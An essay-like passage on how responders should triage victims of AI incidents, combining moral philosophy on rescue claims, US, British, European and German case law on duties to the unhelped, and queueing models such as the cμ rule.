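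Pummer's complaint will therefore not persuade anyone who shares Anscombe's doubts. But anyone who accepts that equal claims add up can also accept the complaint, and should conclude that a team that saved the one for no special reason would wrong each of the five.

### Duties owed to somebody in particular

A directed duty is a duty that one person owes to another. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace gives an example in a 2019 interview for the *Recently Published Book Spotlight* series on the American Philosophical Association's blog. If you promise to comment on a friend's manuscript over the summer, you owe the comments to your friend, who has a claim against you. In *The Moral Nexus*, Wallace argues that all morality between persons has this form. On this view, people owe it to strangers on a pavement not to block their way, even though they have promised them nothing.

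In a review of Wallace's book *The Moral Nexus*, published under the same title, Kumar (2020) explains that on Wallace's account we wrong someone when we fail to give their claim its proper place in deciding what to do, whatever happens to them afterwards. A team that never considered the chatbot's user would therefore wrong the user even if a neighbour stepped in and nobody died, but it might not wrong the user if it took their claim seriously and still went to the hospital.

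Wallace also describes an unusual kind of claim that people in need have against those who could help them. A person in poverty cannot demand that a particular rich person help her, only that he contribute his fair share to a joint effort. This view is closer to Anscombe's than Wallace's language of claims suggests. If the user's claim against the team is similar, the team satisfies it by doing its share of the rescuing, even if it does so elsewhere.

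Kumar doubts that rich people wrong each poor person by giving nothing. He thinks they act wrongly because no principle that allowed it could be justified to people in need. Those people may hold the rich to account for this even though they had no claim on them. If Kumar is right, Pummer's second premise is false. A team that let five patients die to save one might then deserve discipline without owing any particular patient an apology. Others reject the premise because they think an act is wrong whenever it fails to produce the most happiness. Pummer objects that this view would also forbid saving a moderately happy person instead of a very happy one.

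According to a University of Passau summary, an article by Lukas Naegeli also finds problems with the scope of Wallace's account and with how much it can explain. *Counting People and Making People Count* (2020) rejects one of Wallace's arguments for a duty to save the greater number and describes two everyday cases in which saving the smaller number seems permissible. So one can accept that all six people have claims and still not know which choice would breach them.

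### What happens to the claim that loses

Suppose that the team considers everybody and goes to the hospital. There are four ways to describe where this leaves the chatbot's user.

| Description | The user's claim to rescue | What the team owes the user afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | Never existed | Nothing |
| Outweighed | Existed, but the patients' claims left nothing of it | Nothing |
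| Overridden | Still exists, though the team was right to act against it | An explanation, and perhaps more |
| Wronged | Still exists, and the team had no adequate reason to act against it | An apology and whatever repair is possible |

The "no claim" description draws on an old distinction between charity and justice. The lecture notes *Taurek's Three Arguments* explain that a charitable person responds to people's needs and a just person respects their rights. Helping is normally a matter of charity, but a promise, a contract or a relationship such as that between doctor and patient can give somebody a right to help, and refusing it then wrongs them. A libertarian who recognised only duties of justice would conclude that response firms owed nothing to the strangers who rang them in October 2026. This view is too lenient, because it would allow a firm with idle staff to ignore five dying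 patients without wronging any of them, and even Anscombe thought that patients could complain of that.

Some reasons to help disappear once something outweighs them. In one of Kiesewetter's examples, Daria notices that her neighbour Belma could use help moving house. If Daria goes to the theatre instead, she owes Belma neither an apology nor help on another day. But Kiesewetter says explicitly that this is not an emergency, and it would be strange to treat the user's death as lightly as a neighbour's having to move house without help.

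Belma's position is different, because Alan promised to help her move. On the day, his child falls ill and he rightly stays at home. Belma could still release him from his promise, so there must be something left to release him from. He ought to tell her he is sorry, perhaps offer to help another day, and contribute if his absence cost her money. Philosophers call what is left over from such a conflict a moral remainder. Bernard Williams described one part of it as agent-regret, which people feel about their own actions and a bystander cannot share. Kiesewetter cites Williams's view that some conflicts leave agent-regret whichever course the person takes, even the better one.

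*Self-Defense and Rights* (Thomson, 1977) provides two terms for such cases. Infringing a right means acting against it, and violating a right means infringing it wrongly. In Thomson's example, a child will die without protein, and the only source is a steak in your locked freezer while you are away for the weekend. I may break in and take it, but I must pay for the steak and the damage afterwards. Thomson takes the debt as proof that you had a right that I not do this. I infringed that right but did not violate it, because I did not act wrongly.

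Someone who thinks rights are absolute has to describe the case differently, perhaps by saying that you only ever had a right that nobody should break into your freezer *wrongly*. Thomson replies that I would then have done nothing you had a right against, so it would be a mystery why I owed you anything. The narrower right also could not explain why the break-in was permissible, because we would already need to know that it was permissible to know that the right didn't cover it. Kiesewetter counts Wallace among those who hold that a right rules out acting against it. On that view, if the team had to go to the hospital, the user had no right to be saved in those circumstances.

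The user may not have had a right that could survive in this way. Alan made a promise and I took a steak, but the team has neither promised the user anything nor taken anything away. Kiesewetter assumes, without defending it, that everyone in a rescue case has a right to be saved, and uses this to argue for saving the larger number. Reasons normally add up, but a right can stop weaker reasons from adding up against it. That is why a surgeon may not kill a healthy person to give organs to five others. But one right cannot block another of the same kind and strength, because each would then defeat the other. In the team's case, the rights of the five patients therefore add up and defeat the user's right, without cancelling it.

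The argument explains why a second team that became free ten minutes later would have to go to the user at once. The team would need no new reason to go, because the user's claim was there all along. The other descriptions miss this. "Overridden" therefore seems the best description when a team chooses well, though people who doubt that strangers have any right to rescue will disagree.

### What the team may still owe

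An explanation is the easiest thing for a response team to give a user it owes something to but did not help. The team can tell the user, or the user's family, that it knew of the danger, where it went instead and why. To do this honestly, it has to write down its reasons at the time, because people later tend to remember a hard choice as easier than it was. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, describes limited aggregation as based on the idea that a rescue decision should respect everyone with a claim, including those the rescuers do not save. Telling people why they were not saved is one way to show that respect.

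An apology is harder, because it usually admits a fault. Kiesewetter thinks people who rightly break a promise should express regret without admitting fault. The response team's leader could sincerely tell the user's family, "I am sorry that we could not come," while believing that the team should make the same choice again.

The case for compensation from the responders is weak. Thomson did not think that permissibly infringing a right always creates a duty to compensate. In Foot's well-known trolley example, the driver of a runaway trolley can steer it away from five workers and towards one. Thomson allows the driver to do this and does not suppose that he must compensate the dead man's heirs. If he owes them nothing for killing the man, it is hard to see why a team should pay for failing to reach somebody. Making responders pay would also penalize firms that sent help, while a company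 that had never trained a responder would pay nothing. The family has a better claim against whoever put the chatbot on the market. The team should cover only costs it caused, for instance if it told an operator to keep staff in overnight and then went elsewhere.

The team can best serve those it turned away by helping them as soon as it is available. This would be too late for the user in the hypothetical case, but most real incidents continue to cause damage, and a firm that keeps a list of the callers it refused can call them back.

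Responders may have an extra reason to help a party they previously left without help, much as Alan's failure to keep his first promise gives him an extra reason to offer Belma another. This reason could decide between two incidents of about the same severity, but it should not put a company that is losing money ahead of a patient in danger, however often responders have passed the company over. Even a small preference would somewhat benefit users of uncommon systems, who would otherwise lose to larger groups every time.

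### How a correct choice can still wrong someone

A team can go to the right place for a bad reason. It might choose the hospital because the hospital's director is an old friend of the team's manager, without anyone asking how many people are in danger at each place. The five patients would survive, but the user's claim would have played no part in the decision, which on Wallace's account is enough to wrong the user. Munoz-Dardé likewise holds that it is wrong to save two people rather than one because the two are rich and the one is poor, even though saving the two would otherwise be permissible.

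The team owes the user an apology and the public a better procedure, even though a fair procedure would have sent it to the same hospital. It does not owe damages for the death, because it would rightly have allowed that death anyway.

If people have a claim to a say, as Henning argues, secrecy can wrong them too. Responders can't hold a hearing in the first hour of an emergency, but they can publish their order of priority beforehand, leaving out anything that would help an attacker, so that people can object while there is time to change it. Callers also need to know at once whether help is coming. If a firm knows at 9 a.m. that it won't come but doesn't tell the caller until 3 p.m., it wrongs the caller even if it was right not to come, because the caller could have spent those six hours looking for other help.

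Firms can also wrong their own clients by promising too much. A firm with 100 responders might sell 60 clients contracts for a team of five within four hours, though it can serve only 20 clients at once. If the contract explains that places are limited, the clients have knowingly bought something like insurance. If it guarantees a team to everyone, the twenty-first client to call has a complaint, even if the firm chose the first 20 well, because the firm wronged that client when it sold a guarantee it could not honor for everyone at once.

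Responders sometimes drop a case after they have begun to help. Foot's doctors are about to give the single patient the drug when the other five arrive, and Foot thinks they should withhold it with regret. A team driving towards the chatbot's user is in much the same position when it hears about the hospital. It may turn round, provided that it tells the user's family immediately.

The team owes people more once they have relied on it. Suppose the team has told the chatbot's operator to stop trying to shut the system down, because those attempts were interfering with the team's work, and the family has stopped ringing other people. If the team now leaves without telling anyone, the user is worse off than if it had never come. Leaving this way comes close to breaching the duty not to injure, which Foot regards as the stricter duty. The team may still be right to leave for five dying patients,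 but it must first put the operator back in control, which might take ten minutes, and hand over what it has learned. It has this duty whether or not the law requires it.

### Shortages that somebody could have prevented

"We could not help everyone" is a good answer only if the shortage itself was excusable. Ruth Barcan Marcus explains why in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980). She argues that a set of principles is consistent as long as people could obey all of them in some possible circumstances. Two duties can therefore conflict through bad luck and both remain real, whereas some philosophers had thought that a conflict meant the principles were flawed or one of the duties was never real. Marcus concludes that people have a further duty to arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts are rarer.

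An agency that closed its night shift in March to save money may be unable to send a second team in October. It could plead that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but it could have kept the night shift, and a debtor who gambles away the rent still owes it. Cavanaugh (2016), in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, finds that Anscombe and Thomson disagreed on the related questions of whether people can put themselves into a moral dilemma and how timing affects the principle that "ought" implies "can".

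The chatbot's user could blame several parties for the shortage of responders. The response team is often the least suitable target, though it is the one that turned the user away. A private firm with ten responders has done more for victims of AI incidents than a company with none, and it would be perverse to blame it for not having twenty. The exceptions are firms that promised more than they could deliver and public agencies whose job is to maintain the service.

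The complaint against the chatbot's developer is stronger and different in kind, because the developer's product created the danger. The developer could have tested the system on conversations about suicide, built a working off switch and kept its own engineers on call, so that the user would not have had to compete with a hospital for an outside team. The user would have some complaint about this even if the team had arrived in time. The developer of the hospital's dosing agent also contributed to the user's predicament, because the agent's failure occupied the team. That link is more remote, but it becomes important if one company supplied the model behind both systems and had not planned for two failures on the same day.

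Governments can see the total demand for responders better than any single firm, and they can tax people to meet it, but no government can prepare for everything. Munoz-Dardé imagines a disease that will kill one teenager in a hundred million unless a country redirects all its spending on education, the arts and the humanities to a cure. Few people would close all the schools to pay for the cure, although the teenager's need could hardly be greater. There is a limit to what one person can claim from everybody else, and a victim who goes without help because of that limit is unlucky rather than wronged.

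Whether a shortage falls within the limit depends on what it would have cost to prevent. Suppose an additional response team costs $5 million a year. If it would save one life a year on average, the cost per life is well below the $13.7 million value of a statistical life, and a government that refused to fund the team would need a good explanation. If the country already has so many teams that another would save one life in a century, the cost is $500 million per life. The government could then justify its refusal even to the person who died, since the same money would have saved many more people elsewhere.

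The hardest cases are those in which a dozen organizations could each have done a little more and none was clearly responsible. Wallace's idea of a fair share suggests that the user could complain to each organization about its own missing contribution, but not about the whole shortage. Kumar would probably say that the organizations acted wrongly without wronging the user. On either view, none can excuse itself by pointing out that the others also did nothing.

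### Whether companies can be wronged

Most of the callers that response firms turned away in October 2026 were companies. According to Kumar, Wallace thinks sufficiently complex organisations can be wronged, because they can understand themselves as having claims and duties. This seems right for promises and honest dealing. A firm that takes a company's retainer and never answers its calls has wronged the company as well as the people who work there.

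Even if a person has a claim to be rescued, a company may not. As Kumar explains Wallace's theory, claims rest on personal interests, which concern how someone's own life goes and what they care about for their own sake. A company can go bankrupt, but it has no life that could go badly. Anscombe's patients could complain because the doctor left a *human* need unmet, and when a company collapses, the people with such needs are its employees, customers and owners. A cryptocurrency exchange without a retainer therefore had little complaint on its own behalf when a response firm refused its call, but customers who stood to lose their savings may have had one.

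Responders should not count these interests twice. In the invented case, each of the five patients at the hospital has a claim to rescue, and the hospital does not add a sixth. If the hospital also has a retainer, it has a separate claim based on the firm's promise.

The two kinds of claim also differ in who can give them up. Someone who has been promised something can usually release the other party from the promise, so a hospital's director could give up the hospital's place in a response firm's queue to help another client. But the director cannot give up the patients' claims to be saved, because those belong to the patients. Even if the director tells the team that the hospital can wait, the team still has to consider whether the patients can safely wait.

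## Court rulings on what is owed to people who were not helped

Someone whom responders wronged may still lose in court, because judges ask whether the responder owed that person a legal duty. Courts in the United States and Britain have usually held that a public service does not owe one just because it knew of the danger and could have helped. No court is known to have ruled on whether responders to an AI incident owed anything to a victim they left waiting. The closest rulings concern violence, illness, fire and intensive-care beds. In several of these cases the rescuers were not short of staff, so the rulings are an imperfect guide to triage.

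### Police and social workers in the United States

*DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989) concerned Joshua DeShaney, a boy in Wisconsin whose father beat him. County social workers first heard of possible abuse in January 1982. A year later a court placed Joshua in a hospital's temporary custody, then returned him to his father. A caseworker visited the home, recorded suspicious injuries to Joshua's head and did nothing more. In March 1984 his father beat Joshua, then four, causing permanent brain damage.

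Joshua and his mother sued the county under the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that the clause limits what the state may do and does not guarantee protection from other people. The state must protect people it locks up, such as prisoners, because they cannot look after themselves. But Joshua was in his father's custody, and the county had neither created the danger nor made him more vulnerable to it.

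Rehnquist's opinion allowed for other legal claims. The county might have acquired a duty under Wisconsin's ordinary negligence law by volunteering to protect Joshua. A state also may not selectively deny protection to minorities it disfavours, because the Constitution separately guarantees equal protection.

Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Wisconsin had directed police, doctors and neighbours to send their suspicions to a single department, which then decided what to do. He argued that a state that cuts off other sources of help and then refuses to help is responsible for the result. His argument did not persuade the majority, but the same argument could be made against a government that told operators to leave the containment of AI incidents to one agency.

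The plaintiff in *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), Jessica Gonzales, had a restraining order against her husband. Colorado law said that police "shall arrest" anyone who violated such an order or, if an arrest was impractical, seek a warrant. According to her complaint, which the justices had to assume was true, her husband took their three daughters on the evening of 22 June 1999. She phoned the police five times, then went to the station at 12:50 a.m. An officer took her report and went to dinner. At about 3:20 a.m. her husband opened fire at the station, and police killed him. They found the three girls dead in his truck.

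Gonzales argued that the statute entitled her to enforcement of the order and that the town had taken this entitlement away without due process. Seven of the nine justices disagreed. Justice Scalia wrote that American police have long had discretion even under laws that seem to require an arrest, partly because they lack the resources to enforce every law and have competing duties. He added that even a truly mandatory duty may serve the public without entitling any particular person to its performance.

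The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, however, found that the failure to protect the girls was discriminatory and violated their right to life, according to WordDisk's *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales*. American courts do not treat the commission's findings as binding.

Victims who sue under state law instead often face the public duty doctrine, which holds that services such as the police owe their duties to the public as a whole, so an individual cannot sue them for performing those duties badly. The main exception is a "special duty" to a particular person. In *Cuffy v. City of New York* (1987), New York's highest court held that the city owes such a duty only if it promised to act, by its words or conduct; it knew that inaction could lead to harm; it had direct contact with the victim; and the victim justifiably relied on the promise.

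States differ in how readily they make exceptions. Scalia cited a Tennessee case in which a restraining order itself created a special duty, and a Washington case in which a city could be liable for failing to make an arrest that a statute required. An American agency that announced it would put hospitals first in an AI emergency would probably owe no individual hospital a special duty, but it might owe one to a hospital it had told that a team was on its way.

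### Two emergency calls in Britain

English courts have also given great weight to what a rescuer tells the caller. In February 1991 a doctor phoned the London Ambulance Service for a patient having an asthma attack. The service accepted the call and later assured the patient's husband, and then the doctor, that the ambulance was only minutes away. It arrived 40 minutes after the first call, having taken 34 minutes to travel 6.5 miles. The patient stopped breathing before she could get treatment. A crew member had falsified the arrival time, and nobody gave a satisfactory reason for the delay.

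In *Kent v. Griffiths* (2000), the Court of Appeal dismissed the ambulance service's appeal against an award of £362,377. Lord Woolf held that the service owed the patient a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable care for her safety, once it accepted the call. The ambulance was for one named patient, and delay would foreseeably harm her. The doctor testified that she would probably have asked the patient's husband to drive if she had known how long the ambulance would take. The patient would therefore have been better off if the service had refused at once.

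Lord Woolf stressed that an ambulance was available and that no other patient needed it. He thought a complaint about how the service divided too few ambulances or staff might not have been suitable for a court. He also thought it most unlikely that a crew would be negligent if, at an accident with several casualties, it mistakenly took a less seriously injured person to hospital first. These remarks were not necessary to decide the case, but they address triage more directly than anything in the American rulings. A response team could rely on them if it accepted two calls and honestly misjudged which was more urgent, but not if it accepted a call and then forgot about it.

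The police owed no such duty in *Michael and others v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015). At 2:29 a.m. on 5 August 2009, Joanna Michael called the emergency number from her home in Cardiff and said that her former partner had attacked her, would be back any minute and had threatened to kill her. A phone mast routed the call to the neighbouring Gwent force, which graded it as needing an immediate response. Gwent's call handler, who later said she had not heard the threat to kill, left it out of the shortened account she passed to South Wales Police. South Wales Police gave the call a lower grade, with a response target of 60 minutes, although the nearest police station was five or six minutes' drive away. Michael called again at 2:43 and screamed, and she was dead when officers arrived eight minutes later.

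The UK Supreme Court ruled by five votes to two that Michael's family could not sue the police for negligence. Lord Toulson wrote that English law does not generally make anyone liable for failing to prevent harm caused by someone else. It makes exceptions when the defendant controlled the person who did the harm or had taken on responsibility for the victim. The call handler had promised only to pass the call on, and had not said how soon help would come or told Michael to stay in the house.

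Lord Toulson was also concerned that the police would have to pay compensation out of money for other services unless they received more public funding, and that the risk of lawsuits might start to determine their priorities. He admitted that the court could not tell whether liability would improve policing or make it more defensive. Lord Kerr, dissenting, thought that police should owe a duty to a particular person when they know of an imminent threat and have the power to act. Lord Toulson objected that the intended victim of a drive-by shooting could then sue the police while an injured bystander could not.

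Together, the two cases give emergency services a reason to promise callers as little as possible, which is a poor incentive if it makes call handlers vague.

A later case shows that a few words on the phone can be enough to accept responsibility. Weightmans' *Emergency services owe duty of care to individual following 999 call* describes how a mother phoned the police because she was worried that her daughter might harm herself and thought she needed hospital treatment. The call handler said that officers would go to the house and call an ambulance if necessary, and told her to "leave that with us". The daughter died. The trial judge found that without these assurances the mother would have called an ambulance or a relative, and that the police therefore owed her daughter a duty. The High Court agreed, though Deka Chambers' *Assumption of responsibility* (2019) criticises the court's reasoning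 and questions the comparison with *Kent*. In the invented case, a responder who told the chatbot user's family to leave everything to the team could take on the same responsibility.

### A real and immediate risk to life

Michael's family lost on negligence, but the Supreme Court let them go to trial on the separate claim that the police had breached her right to life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The test for such a claim comes from *Osman v. The United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1998. In March 1988 Paul Paget-Lewis, who had taught Ahmet Osman, shot Ahmet's father dead and wounded Ahmet. The family argued that the police had missed several chances to stop Paget-Lewis.

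Under the test, a state breaches its duty if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life from someone else's crime and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers that might have prevented it. The family did not have to prove gross negligence. But the judges said the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, who have to make choices about priorities and resources. They found by 17 votes to three that there was no breach of the right to life, because there was no decisive moment when the police should have known that the family's lives were in immediate danger.

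The judges did find that English courts had breached the family's right to a hearing by, in effect, giving the police blanket immunity from negligence suits. The European court reconsidered its understanding of English negligence law in *Z and Others v. United Kingdom* (2001). The majority in *Michael* treated the police like other public bodies, with no special immunity.

In Europe, a public agency that learned from a chatbot's logs that a particular user was about to die would therefore have to take that danger seriously, but it could defend sending its only team to five dying patients instead. The test protects only life, so it would not help the victims of $40 thefts. Its wording also refers to crimes, which a malfunctioning chatbot does not commit, but that may not matter much because the same court has since applied the right to life to industrial hazards.

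### Two German rulings on intensive care

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered triage itself. During the COVID-19 pandemic, German medical associations recommended that hospitals short of intensive-care beds rank patients mainly by their chance of survival, taking frailty and existing diseases into account. Nine people with disabilities and pre-existing conditions complained to the court. Reuters reported that they feared they would always come last.

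In December 2021 the court ruled for them. The German constitution forbids discrimination on grounds of disability, and the court held in *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021) that the state must also protect disabled people from discrimination by others. This duty applies even when doctors intend no harm. The court considered, for example, the risk that unconscious stereotyping could lead a doctor to underestimate a disabled patient's chances. It found that the legislature had breached its duty by doing nothing, and told it to act without delay. The court did not prescribe a particular rule, according to Reuters' *German court rules that the disabled must get fair triage treatment* (2021).

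Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act, which the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) describes. Doctors could rank patients only by their current, short-term probability of survival, not by disability, age or frailty. Two experienced doctors generally had to examine the patients independently and agree on the decision. The section also banned "ex-post triage", which means taking treatment from one patient to give it to another. The section applied only when an infectious disease had contributed to the shortage, so it would not have covered a shortage caused by an AI incident alone.

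Fourteen doctors, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged the section. In an order of 23 September 2025, published on 4 November, the court declared all of section 5c void. Freedom of occupation under the constitution includes a doctor's freedom to decide how to treat patients, and only a valid law can restrict it. Section 5c was not valid because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. Deutscher Behindertenrat, a council of disability organisations, explains that the federal power over infectious diseases did not cover the rule because it dealt with the consequences of a pandemic rather than with fighting one. Two of the eight judges dissented.

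The court did not decide whether survival probability was a fair criterion or whether the ban on ex-post triage was justified. It rejected the doctors' separate argument about freedom of conscience because they had not described specific treatment decisions. The 2021 duty to protect disabled people remains. Germany's 16 states can now pass their own triage laws, and the federal and state commissioners for disabled people have called on them to agree on uniform rules.

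A public agency that ranks AI incidents could face both of these problems. If it put the quickest repairs first, it might leave a service for blind people until last because engineers found the screen-reading software hard to test. The rule would not mention disability, but disabled people would regularly wait longest. And if the federal government of a country like Germany ordered private response firms to follow its ranking, a firm could question whether the government had the power to restrict its work.

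### What responders and developers may owe

Some countries, such as Germany and France, require rescue more generally and can punish a bystander who fails to give reasonable help in an emergency. But the British and American cases suggest that when a public agency leaves someone without help, arguing that it ranked the victims badly is less likely to succeed in court than pointing to a promise, discrimination or something the agency did that made matters worse.

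A private response firm usually owes even less to strangers, since the common law imposes no general duty to rescue. In October 2026, Sygnia could probably refuse callers who had no contract with it without being liable to them. A retainer, however, is a contract and creates a duty to the client. A firm that guaranteed a team within four hours could not excuse a late arrival merely by showing that it had sensibly gone to a hospital first, unless the contract allowed for that. A firm that accepts a new client's call without a contract may also owe a duty, especially if the client stops looking for other help. The argument for this duty is strongest when delay threatens someone's health, as it did in *Kent*, and less certain when a company could lose only money.

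Responders can also be liable for making an incident worse. In 1997 the Court of Appeal held that English fire brigades had no duty to answer calls but could be liable if they carelessly increased the danger. In one of the cases before it, a fire officer had ordered a building's sprinklers switched off. An AI response team could make a similar mistake by disabling a filter that was blocking most, but not all, harmful outputs.

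A developer whose own agent is stealing money or giving patients the wrong doses is in a weaker legal position than a rescuer, because the rule that protected the police in *Michael* concerns harm done by somebody else. A court could also examine how the developer built and tested the agent, so a shortage of engineers during the incident would not excuse carelessness months earlier.

Courts have begun to consider whether AI developers are liable for deaths, but not how developers choose which victims to help. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue negligence and product-liability claims against the company behind a chatbot that her 14-year-old son had used before he killed himself. The ruling came before any trial and concerned how the company had designed and released the chatbot.

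When criminals misuse an AI system that is not defective, the developer can argue that somebody else did the harm. Its liability may then depend largely on how much control it had. In the *Dorset Yacht* case of 1970, the House of Lords held that prison officers could be liable after young offenders in their charge escaped and damaged a yacht. Lord Toulson called it the classic example of liability for failing to control somebody else, but noted that judges had set narrow limits on such liability. A developer that runs its model on its own servers and can see an attacker using it has some of the control that the prison officers had. Once a developer releases the model's weights, it loses that control, and victims would have to argue that the release was careless.

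## Mathematical models and simulations of who should be helped first

Courts mostly leave the order of help to the responders, who can treat everyone fairly and still choose an order that allows far more harm than necessary. Researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of how to use limited resources, have studied such problems since the 1950s, mainly for factories, computers and hospitals. Responders can use their models to find the order that allows the least harm, if they can estimate how fast each incident does harm and how long it will take to contain. The models assume that harms to different people can be added up, which Taurek and others deny.

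### The cμ rule

The simplest result applies when one team faces several incidents, each of which does harm at a steady rate until the team contains it. The team should start with the incident that has the highest harm per hour divided by the hours needed to contain it. Queueing theorists call this the cμ rule ("c-mu"). Here c is the harm per hour, which the theory calls a waiting cost, and μ is the rate at which the team contains such incidents, so an incident that takes h hours has a μ of 1/h. Sun, Argon and Ziya, in *Patient Triage and Prioritization under Austere Conditions*, trace research on the rule back to a 1956 paper by Smith. *Asymptotic Optimality of cμ-Rule for LLM Inference Scheduling under Memory Constraint* (2026) proves that the rule minimises the total waiting cost in an idealised model of a server that answers requests to language models.

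Suppose an AI agent in incident A does 6 units of harm an hour and takes six hours to contain, while an agent in incident B does 4 units an hour and takes two hours. The cμ rule divides harm per hour by hours to contain, so A scores 6/6 = 1 and B scores 4/2 = 2, which puts B first. A team that followed the rule would contain B at hour 2, after 8 units of harm, and A at hour 8, after 48, for a total of 56. A team that ranked by severity alone would start with A, because it does more harm per hour. That team would contain A at hour 6, after 36 units, and B at hour 8, after 32, for a total of 68.

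The rule works because whichever incident goes first makes the other wait. Starting with A makes B wait six hours at 4 units an hour, which costs 24 units. Starting with B makes A wait two hours at 6 units an hour, which costs 12. In general, incident i should go before incident j if

cᵢ/hᵢ > cⱼ/hⱼ.

The same comparison applies to any two neighbouring incidents in a longer list, so a team can improve any order that breaks the rule by swapping neighbours until none are out of place.

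Hospitals can gain from the same idea. *A New Triage System for Emergency Departments* uses models calibrated with hospital data and finds that ranking patients by both urgency and the expected complexity of their care works better than ranking them by urgency alone. But Ding reports in *Patient Prioritization in ED Triage Systems* that emergency departments do not use complexity as a major criterion.

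A scheduler can estimate the numbers it needs if similar cases keep arriving. *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018) studies a scheduler that starts without the average time for each type of case and uses running averages instead. With a single server, the extra harm from lacking this information at the start stays below a fixed amount however long the system runs. *Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* (2021) studies the case where the harm per hour is uncertain. Responders to a new type of AI failure have no such averages in the first hour, but they may not need exact figures. In the example, B should go first unless A would take less than three hours, so the six-hour estimate for A could be wrong by almost half without changing the order.

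### Deadlines

Suppose A does a further 30 units of harm unless the team contains it by hour 7, perhaps because the backups of the data it is corrupting expire then. If the team starts with B, it contains A an hour too late and the total harm rises to 86 units. If it starts with A, the total is still 68, so the team should now start with A. The cμ rule gives the wrong answer here because it uses only the current rate of harm.

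In 1995 Van Mieghem proposed a generalised rule for cases that become more costly as they wait, which recalculates the ranking from the current cost at each moment. Li, Gurushankar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule*, point out that it can still do badly with deadlines. If a case costs nothing before its deadline and a great deal afterwards, the generalised rule gives it priority only once the deadline has passed. Their alternative ranks a case that has waited for time t by

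W(t) = μ × E[c(t + X)],

which is the completion rate multiplied by the expected harm per hour at a later time. The look-ahead X is random, with an average of 1/(μ − λ), where λ is the rate at which similar cases arrive. A team that can contain two such incidents a day looks ahead one day on average if one arrives each day, and five days if 1.8 arrive. A busier team should therefore start earlier on work that has a deadline.

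In simulations, this index did better than all the earlier rules that Li and colleagues tried. But it assumes a steady stream of cases and a server that can switch between them freely, and neither assumption holds in a short crisis. With two or three incidents, a team can write out every possible order and add up the harm for each.

### Shared causes

A and B might have the same cause, such as a faulty update to the model behind both agents. If the team can fix that cause in five hours, both incidents continue until then and do (6 + 4) × 5 = 50 units of harm. This is less harm than if the team handled the incidents one after the other, in either order, with or without the deadline.

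| | A first | B first | Fix the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady harm only | 68 | 56 | 50 |
| 30 more units unless the team contains A by hour 7 | 68 | 86 | 50 |

The team can rarely be sure that the incidents share a cause. Suppose, ignoring the deadline, that it works on the common fix for five hours, finds that the incidents are unrelated, and only then starts on B. The total is then 50 + 56 = 106, so trying the common fix is worthwhile only if the chance of a shared cause is above about 89 percent. If the team can tell after one hour whether the fix will work, the chance only needs to be above 62.5 percent. The most useful first step may therefore be to find a quick test of whether the cause is shared.

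The incident-management consultant behind Great Circle, who used to run incident response at Slack, also warns against merging incidents too soon. Simultaneous incidents are common (Slack often had half a dozen open on a weekday), but related ones are much less common, and a merged response is hard to separate again. AI incidents may share a cause more often than Slack's did, since so many AI applications depend on a few models.

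The same account explains who might do these calculations. Each incident at Slack had its own commander, and commanders usually settled conflicts among themselves. About twice a year they could not, typically because several risky fixes each needed exclusive use of the software release system. A senior person then set priorities across all the incidents, usually for about an hour. Separate response firms have no such person above them, so each may rank its own cases well, but nobody compares cases across firms.

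### A small chance of a large loss

Incident C is doing no harm yet. If it is dangerous, it will cause 5,000 units of harm unless the team immediately spends an hour checking it. The check delays containing A and B by an hour each, which adds 10 units of harm in total, ignoring the deadline. If p is the chance that C is dangerous, the check prevents 5,000p units on average, so it reduces expected harm when p is above 10/5,000, or 0.2 percent.

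The threshold can be calculated exactly, but the chance compared with it may be little more than a guess. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the check prevents an average loss of 25 units at a cost of 10, but at 0.05 percent it prevents only 2.5. The size of the loss is also uncertain, and doubling it halves the threshold, so an operator who wants help quickly has a reason to describe the worst outcome imaginable.

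A single check is still fairly easy to defend, because a needless one wastes 10 units, whereas skipping one when the true chance is 2 percent loses 90 on average. But the waste adds up over many reports. If fifty arrive, each with a true chance of 0.02 percent, checking them all uses 500 units to prevent an average loss of 50. A team would be slow to learn this from experience, because it would need about 1,500 false alarms in a row to be 95 percent confident that the chance was below 0.2 percent.

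Sun and colleagues studied a related choice, in which one medical worker facing a group of patients can either treat somebody at random or first spend time finding out who is most urgent, which delays everyone's treatment. They found that sorting is worthwhile when many patients are waiting but not when there are only a few. A worker who finds an urgent patient should normally treat that person at once instead of sorting everybody first. Their mathematical results assume that the harm from waiting grows at a constant rate, which the available data on trauma patients contradict, but some policies based on those results also did well in more realistic simulations. An AI response team that skips its initial questions because too many people are calling may therefore be making a mistake.

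### Scheduling models for mass-casualty events

The cμ rule assumes that every case waits until someone deals with it, but in a disaster some patients die before anyone treats them. *Scheduling Impatient Jobs in a Clearing System with Insights on Patient Triage* (Argon, Ziya and Righter, 2008) models one medical team and a fixed number of patients, each of whom survives for an unknown time without treatment. The team cannot interrupt a treatment and aims to start treating as many patients as possible before they die.

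If the most urgent patients are also the quickest to treat, they should always go first. If they take longer to treat, the best choice can depend on how many people are waiting. In a hypothetical example with AI incidents, urgent incidents take four hours to contain and are lost unless the team starts at once, while others take one hour and can wait up to eight hours for the team to start. With one of each, the team should take the urgent incident first, because it can then save both. With ten of each, the team saves six incidents if it starts with an urgent one (that one and five others), but nine if it skips the urgent ones.

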